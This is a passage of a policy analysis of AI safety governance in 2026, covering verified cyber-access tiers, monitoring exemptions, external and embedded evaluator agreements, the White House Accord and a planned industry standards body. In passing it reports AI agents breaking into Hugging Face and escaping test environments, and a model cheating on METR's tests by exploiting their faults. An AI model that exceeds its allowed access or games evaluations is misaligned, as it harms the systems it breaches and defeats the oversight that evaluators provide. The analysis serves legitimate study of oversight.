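In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of partners and roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release (Fortune, 2026). It later invited about 150 more organisations. OpenAI's own programme was less restrictive. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed verification checks, according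 to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It also trained a "cyber-permissive" version of GPT-5.4 for this work. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's help page.

In October Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers:

- Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software, is open to individuals as well as organisations.
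- Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, allows up to 75 users. Applicants need evidence such as professional certifications or a record of finding flaws.
- Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing's members are moving to this tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

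Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards for these users. It still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier, and its biology safeguards stay in place.

Some organisations, however, can combine two exemptions. Anthropic normally requires data retention from everyone in the programme, so that it can compensate for weaker filters with closer monitoring. But organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can join and keep that exemption for internal use. On Bedrock, they are the only customers who can join, because of the problem with human review. As a result, nobody keeps records for the Bedrock users with the weakest filters. These organisations have passed more checks than ordinary customers, but a stolen account at one of them would be especially useful to an attacker.

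### Erosion or justified exceptions?

An exemption is easier to defend if the common standard permits it, its criteria are public, and an outside party can check how the company applies them.

| Exemption | Does the common standard permit it? | Are the criteria public? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters or monitoring off on Azure | Not prohibited | Partly | No known way |
| Zero retention for Fable | Not prohibited | Only in outline | No known way |
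| Anthropic's verified access for security work | Not prohibited | Mostly | The US government, in the top tier |

The common standards are too general to determine whether these exemptions are allowed. The White House and Seoul commitments don't require a particular filter or retention period. An exemption would break the Seoul commitments only if it pushed a severe risk above the company's own threshold.

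How much exemptions weaken monitoring depends partly on how much of the traffic is exempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring catches 80% of serious misuse by non-exempt customers and none by exempt ones, and that misuse is spread evenly across all traffic. If exempt customers account for 5% of the traffic, monitoring still catches 76% of misuse overall. If they account for 40%, it catches only 48%. Careful vetting would reduce the loss, since exempt customers should then misuse the model less than others. The companies do not appear to publish how much of their traffic is exempt or how often they find misuse in it.

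The security programmes are the easiest exceptions to justify. They aim to reduce the same risk as the filters, and Anthropic's published criteria are detailed enough for applicants to predict whether they will be accepted. The temporary exemptions from data retention for Fable are harder to justify on safety grounds, because Anthropic has explained publicly why it needs the data. Their end date and the planned replacement make them less worrying than Azure's exemptions, which have no comparable deadline.

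Government review provides a real check, but it is not fully independent. In June 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government would approve early access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). At the time, the government was also seeking "any lawful use" terms for its own military contracts. It may be good at keeping dangerous tools from foreign hackers but have little reason to object when a developer relaxes safeguards for an agency or a favoured contractor. An independent tester could examine the less restricted models with fewer conflicts of interest, but would need the developer's agreement.

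## Testing agreements negotiated one company at a time

An outside tester can usually examine an unreleased model only with the developer's permission, and each developer negotiates its own terms. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would involve outside experts in testing, but the promises set no minimum for what those experts could see or publish.

### What the terms decide

A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while training it. Its own staff may use some of them long before customers get one. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argued that outsiders need to see the model at these earlier stages. It said tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke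 into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

An agreement also has to specify whether the model's safeguards are on during testing. Tests with safeguards on measure how well they block dangerous requests, while tests with them off measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. A developer has good reason to control access to a model without safeguards. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

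The remaining terms cover how much time the tester has, who owns the results and who may publish them. All these terms matter because two companies could agree to very different ones and both truthfully advertise "independent testing before release".

| Term | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Final version only | Final version and earlier checkpoints |
| Time | One week before release | Three months, starting during training |
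| Safeguards | On | Tests with them on and off |
| Owner of the results | The company | The tester |
| Publication | Only with the company's approval | The tester decides, but the company can remove trade secrets |

Suppose each model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If A's model has one, A's tester has a 30% chance of finding it, and A allows publication half the time, so the public has a 15% chance of hearing about it (0.3 × 0.5). If B's model has one, B's tester has an 80% chance of finding it and a 95% chance of being able to publish, so the public has a 76% chance of hearing about it (0.8 × 0.95).

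If testers never report a flaw that isn't there, and r is the chance that the public hears of a real one, the chance that a flaw exists after no bad news appears is

0.2(1 − r) / [0.2(1 − r) + 0.8].

For A this is about 18%, so the test has barely reduced the original 20%. For B it is about 6%. A tester needs both access and publication rights, because giving A's tester only B's publication rights would reduce A's figure to just 15%, and giving the tester only B's access would reduce it to 13%.

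### The agreements with governments

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

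Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. The institute also could not have ordered a company to change a model. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the American, British and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers. They also reported a criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

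The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement did:

- CAISI tests models before and after release, and can do so in classified settings.
- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.
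- Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.
- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased.

Forty evaluations since the 2024 memoranda is about two a month. NIST did not break the figure down by developer or say whether any evaluation had led a company to delay or change a release.

CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the federal AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified these as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither version of the agreements appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new terms are stricter or looser. NIST's 2024 announcement focused mostly on safety risks and ways to reduce them. Its 2026 announcement focused on national security and international competition, and did not mention the British institute.

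Since then the public has learned less from the testing. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre, renamed again with "Super Intelligence" in its title, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the government to alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

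Nothing on the public record suggests that a developer asked for this silence. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But a company can still say that the government tested its model, and the public now learns very little from that claim.

In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). A common framework might have made the separate agreements easier to compare. But the government had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

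Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, began with promises of access that four developers made at Bletchley in 2023 but were slow to keep. Cooperation later improved, at least with OpenAI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes among its outside testers and said that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

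### What private evaluators agree to

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with private testers. A tester may use its results for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval to publish them. The terms of the contract are also confidential.

The definition of a "non-public model" gives OpenAI more control than it first appears to, because it covers every version and snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date. Suppose a tester examines an early checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the version that customers eventually get. Only the last becomes public on release day. Results from the other two may well be more revealing, but they apparently remain confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication. Under another extract, most confidentiality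 duties end after two years, though not those for trade secrets.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy can be a matter of judgement, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published both figures and said neither was a robust measurement. A developer with a right of approval could have pressed METR to publish only the figure it preferred.

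METR (2026) warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". There is no sign that OpenAI used this right. METR said it had an informal understanding with the company that the review was only about confidentiality, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

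The scope of a review can matter as much as the right to publish it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI asked METR to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations but described the scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments, so reviewing the method was the best use of their time. That argument is fair, but saying that METR reviewed the method is still a much weaker claim than saying it tested the model.

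OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some testers decline the payment, which removes one conflict of interest. They still have reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because their work depends on seeing unreleased models.

Separate agreements can also support a shared exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. Each developer still approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of product launches, so a developer could not postpone scrutiny by delaying a release.

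### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their findings in August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to trick them out of their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while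 OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

A rival can be a good tester because it has the expertise and does not need the other company's fees or goodwill to stay in business. But two companies that test each other might each be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. The published criticism of both companies' models suggests that they did not simply praise each other, though outsiders cannot know what either left out.

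The exercise could not have stopped a release, because the models were already on the market. The companies also used different tests, so the results don't produce a ranking. Even so, the private agreement gave both rivals more scrutiny than either had to accept.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman matched the pledge for OpenAI the same month.

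A small precedent came after the Hugging Face incident, when two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. But six days was short for so much evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

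The new arrangements last longer, but their terms vary widely. Publication terms were hard to agree on. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set out its own principles for assessors on 22 September, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay is easier to justify for a security hole that attackers could use than for a finding about how a company makes its decisions.

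| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with agreed models, periods and employees | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence |
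| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and internal tests | Own conclusions, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they evaluate. METR's team has Anthropic hardware and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what the company removed.

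METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report under these terms, shows how much a developer can withhold without a veto. The report, published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which may itself be a safety concern. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.

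On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

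Some of these terms protect the assessors. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

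Still, the assessors can see far less than an employee can. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and chooses which employees Apollo can interview. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in an NPR report, carried by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has agreed to discuss a broader Transluce assessment in early 2027.

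Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but argued that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He seems to be right on both points. This case comes closer than most to erosion by agreement, because two leading developers had publicly accepted similar pledges and OpenAI then signed private agreements that provide less. But the shortfall came from what OpenAI was willing to offer, not from the agreements themselves. The agreements also gave outsiders more access than they had before September, though less than was promised.

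### Do separate agreements block a common rule?

One objection to all these arrangements is that they take the place of a common testing rule. Developers can point to their evaluators when legislators ask who checks their models. Confidential contracts also keep from legislators the information they would need to write a good rule, such as how often developers refuse requests for access.

Bargaining one at a time may also favour the developers. A developer that deals with several evaluators can offer each one different terms, and an evaluator that insists on the right to publish may worry about losing the work to a less demanding competitor. OpenAI's four assessors have different levels of access, and Mother Jones reported that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not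 amount to much" if evaluators lack access and resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions.

The reply is that there was no common rule to displace. NIST called the 2024 memoranda the first of their kind, and the institute that signed them had no power to demand anything. If it had refused to negotiate with each company separately, it would probably have had no access to unreleased models. The private contracts have also improved in some respects. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms required evaluators to get the company's approval before publishing, but by late 2026 METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic without permission and report that the company had redacted the evidence. According to Reuters, Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations, so evaluators evidently have some bargaining power too.

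The reply is more convincing about the past than about the future. There is no good evidence that a separate agreement has blocked a common rule, and some of the agreements have produced experience that such a rule would need. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. That was true of binding standards, but evaluators have begun to write their own. Transluce will describe its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. If every developer had to disclose its testing terms in the same format, the public could at least compare one company's terms with another's.

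Terms that were reasonable for a first experiment become less reasonable if they turn into the norm. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If each company alone decides what its auditor may see, all six could meet that deadline while facing very different levels of scrutiny.

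## Standards written by a small group of leading companies

Leading companies can also weaken a standard by writing its replacement. Their conduct is then judged against the new text, so they do not have to break a promise or hide a contract. In late 2026 the largest AI developers were working on several common standards, some with governments and some among themselves, and critics accused them of protecting their own position.

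### How a private standard can displace a stricter one

Suppose an existing pledge calls for ten safety tests. Three leading developers each run seven of them but have only five in common. If they write a new standard that requires only those five, all three comply from the first day, and each can drop two of the tests it now runs.

The choice of tests can matter more than their number. A test of whether a model refuses plainly worded requests for help with a weapon is much easier to pass than one in which experts spend a week trying to trick it into helping. A company could describe either as "biosecurity testing".

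The companies can then offer their standard to lawmakers. A legislature with few technical staff gets a finished text and an assurance that it is workable, since the leading companies already follow it. Once the standard is law, a company that meets it can answer anyone who cites the older pledge by saying that it complies with the law. The White House promises of 2023 are especially vulnerable because they lapse once regulations cover the same issues. Companies could argue that a weak testing law had ended a stronger promise on testing.

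Companies can legitimately offer lawmakers proposals. OpenAI did so openly on 2 June 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Because the blueprint was public, Khan (2026) was able to examine it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Outsiders could not do the same after the White House met the leading developers on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

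Ordinary standard-setting by experts also depends on people from leading companies, who often know the technology best. But a good standards body publishes its drafts, answers objections and gives a vote to some of the people who bear the risk. If a new standard doesn't require any of the companies that wrote it to change anything, and a stricter standard already existed, the new one probably just describes what those companies already do. Such a standard can still be useful if it brings less careful companies up to the same level.

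### The White House Accord, line by line

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It followed weeks of disclosures about AI agents escaping from test environments and breaking into outside systems. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord, which opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then lists four commitments.

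**Internal controls.** Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The 2023 promises concentrated on tests before release, so this commitment goes further by covering training. But a company could find a serious danger and still release the model without breaking this commitment. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have to stop if no safeguard could keep the risk below its threshold.

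The same line contains the Accord's most demanding promise, that companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic would both have broken this promise if it had been in force earlier in the year.

**An internal team** checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. The company decides what each control is intended to do, so a filter designed to stop half of all attempts to get help with chemical weapons would meet this standard if it stopped half.

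An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes the same check from outside the company. This wording does not require the auditor to judge whether the controls are good enough, though an auditor might well comment on that. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that there is no single testing method. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the arrangement to the independent audits that banks and public companies already undergo. The comparison is a little generous, because a financial auditor applies accounting rules that the client did not write.

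**A board committee** of independent directors receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. How much the committee adds depends on the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, for example, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

The signatories also agree to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. This may be the most important line, because it gives six companies the job of deciding what "robust" controls are.

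The National Law Review describes the four layers as what companies "should" do. In technical standards, "should" normally marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The Accord's last sentence is firmer, describing each company as "committed to doing this". But there are no penalties, no agency supervises compliance, and Trump called the document "morally binding". He also suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

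The Cato Institute, which broadly welcomes the Accord, thinks the FTC could punish a company that breaks its public promise. It also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what the government may do to a company that fails its audit. It argues that a vague power to punish could be abused, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### The December milestones

The Accord gained some detail on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six signatories. CNA reported these dates from the White House's statement:

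| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors arrive up to a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. They could help write the standards, but would then be judging their own advice. "Minimum internal standards" could also mean either one minimum for all six companies or six separate ones. If each company sets its own, the companies with the weakest controls can set the lowest minimums.

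The dates still matter because anyone can now check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. Before the meeting, a company could have put off hiring one indefinitely without missing a deadline.

### What the signatories had asked for

Earlier in September, several signatories had publicly asked for much more. In his 12 September essay, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators with permanent access, common safety standards among the leading labs, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Musk also suggested that rival labs test one another's models before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked the government to set formal standards and create a regulator, according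 to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

| Request in September | Who made it | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Slower improvement of capabilities | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Nothing |
| Evaluators with permanent access | Amodei | An external auditor, with no stated level of access |
| Tests of rivals' models before release | Musk | Nothing |
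| Common safety standards | Amodei | Regular meetings to write them |
| Government standards and a regulator | Lehane | A remark that later laws "may make sense" |
| Coordination between governments | Amodei | Nothing |

One likely reason for the gap is that all six signatories had to accept the text, including the least willing. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called warnings about AI irresponsible. After the signing, Zuckerberg described the Accord as "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start". But the White House might have resisted stronger terms even if all six companies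 had wanted them, because Trump had dismissed safety warnings as hoaxes.

The September statements were proposals that nobody had accepted as a standard, so this gap is not erosion. The Accord is better judged against the promises of 2023 and 2024. It adds an internal team and a board committee, but contains no threshold at which a company must stop and no promise to publish reports on new models. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

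The Accord does not cancel the older promises, although companies might quietly let them lapse. After Trump won the election in November 2024, FedScoop asked sixteen companies whether they would keep the promises they had made to the Biden administration. FedScoop reported in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* that only some said they would, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Their silence suggests that a voluntary pledge depends partly on the government that asked for it, although declining to comment is not the same as withdrawing.

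### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies had a joint body long before the Accord. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum after making commitments to the White House in 2023, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a more powerful body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea came from Hassabis, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted it to have substantial funding, mostly from industry. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a standards body even before Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create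 an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its members pay for it, as AI companies would largely pay for SAFA. But FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. SAFA would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Without a law requiring membership, a company that disliked SAFA's rules could presumably leave.

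The founders first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected publicly. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

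By that account, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The power to define earlier promises carries the greatest risk of weakening common standards. Under the Seoul commitments, for instance, each company decides when a risk becomes intolerable. SAFA could greatly improve on this by setting a common threshold that outsiders can check. But it could also set that threshold just above what its founders' next models can do. Either would look like a clarification of an existing promise, and only someone who understood the tests could tell the difference.

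The working group has not settled whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. SAFA's enforcement powers are also unknown. SAFA would write the criteria for which models need assessment, and it does not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

Some of the people under consideration come from outside industry. Possible leaders include Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is a possible scientific adviser. Her expertise would be valuable, but SAFA plans to certify auditors and METR is one, so she would probably have to stay out of some decisions. Some candidates had not been formally approached.

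The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Information and the outlets that followed its reporting described only a plan, though some aggregator sites have reported that SAFA already exists. No reliable source appears to have reported a launch as of early December. If SAFA starts next year, the Accord's signatories will have had to hire their auditors before SAFA could certify any.

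### Choosing which standards to sign

A company that can choose among several voluntary standards may sign the ones that fit what it already does. In November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. They will also disclose their models' risks and follow common technical standards.

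The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the call remains open. Two months earlier, Google and Meta had signed the Accord, which contains no promise to shut anything down. That difference may have influenced them, but there are other possible explanations, such as reluctance to join a foreign initiative that the United States had not joined. It is not clear how anyone would enforce the Paris call.

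The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows what changes when there is a law in the background. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from close to a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025 the main developers had divided as follows:

| What they signed | Developers |
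|---|---|
| The whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
| The safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta |

Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. But the code is only one way to show compliance with the Act, so Meta gave up a convenient option by refusing to sign and still had to comply. The same applies to xAI for the two chapters it did not sign. A company that declines the Paris call or the Accord has no such duty, so it loses some goodwill but can carry on as before.

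Companies also choose which agreements to sign, which makes it harder to say what the common standard is. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Accord, the Paris call and the whole European code, while Meta has signed only the Accord. All three can truthfully say they follow an international or national AI safety standard.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limit how powerful their models may become until researchers are better able to understand and monitor them. This would be much harder to satisfy with existing practice. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Altman endorsed the idea.

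The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would prevent developers from going below a set perplexity until the agreed milestone.

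Developers can calculate this measure during training, before a model has done any harm. However, scores depend on the text and on how a model divides it into fragments, so the companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on. A developer can also make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions. Pachocki presumably had such problems in mind when he mentioned "other measurements". He did not say what the first limit should be or when it would begin.

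The level of the floor would determine which developers it restricts most. Suppose three developers' best models have perplexities of 5.0, 5.4 and 6.0 on the agreed test. A floor of 4.9 would stop the leader almost at once and let the others catch up. A floor of 4.0 would stop nobody for some time. If the floor were 5.2 but existing models were exempt, the leader could keep selling a model that neither rival was allowed to match.

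Such an agreement would resemble the German carmakers' in form, since rivals would promise not to go beyond a certain point. The carmakers limited how much pollution they would remove, whereas Pachocki would limit the capability that creates the danger. Outsiders would still need to see the measurements to know that the companies had limited that capability.

### Protection for incumbents or the best coordination available?

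In September, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected that a few companies might draft the rules for their own benefit and shut others out of the process. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which is consistent with objecting to how the rules are made rather than to having them. Both Cohere and the companies it criticises have a commercial interest in the argument.

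Even a well-designed standard can favour large companies, because compliance costs do not fall in proportion to revenue. If a full outside audit costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% from one with sales of $50 million. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become this kind of barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. The Cato Institute has a similar concern about the Accord, since smaller companies had no say in it and may eventually have to follow its rules. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that the labs' requests for antitrust waivers could be seen as "moat digging".

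But some evidence does not fit this reading well. The three founders of SAFA first asked for federal oversight, which would have given them less control. If the first round leaves out Meta and most open developers, the founders will initially pay for tests that some competitors avoid. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would probably have designed the scheme to cover them from the start, though it could still extend the rules to them later.

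The case for the companies' efforts is that nobody else was ready to act. Congress had moved slowly before the midterm elections, and the White House had told the labs to work out standards themselves. If companies refused all coordination until a law passed, every developer could be left racing the others. A standard written by three companies could also be tested and corrected before it became law.

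Critics reply that private coordination can make a law less likely. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. A member of the Frontier Model Forum's working circle raised a milder objection to SAFA, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation.

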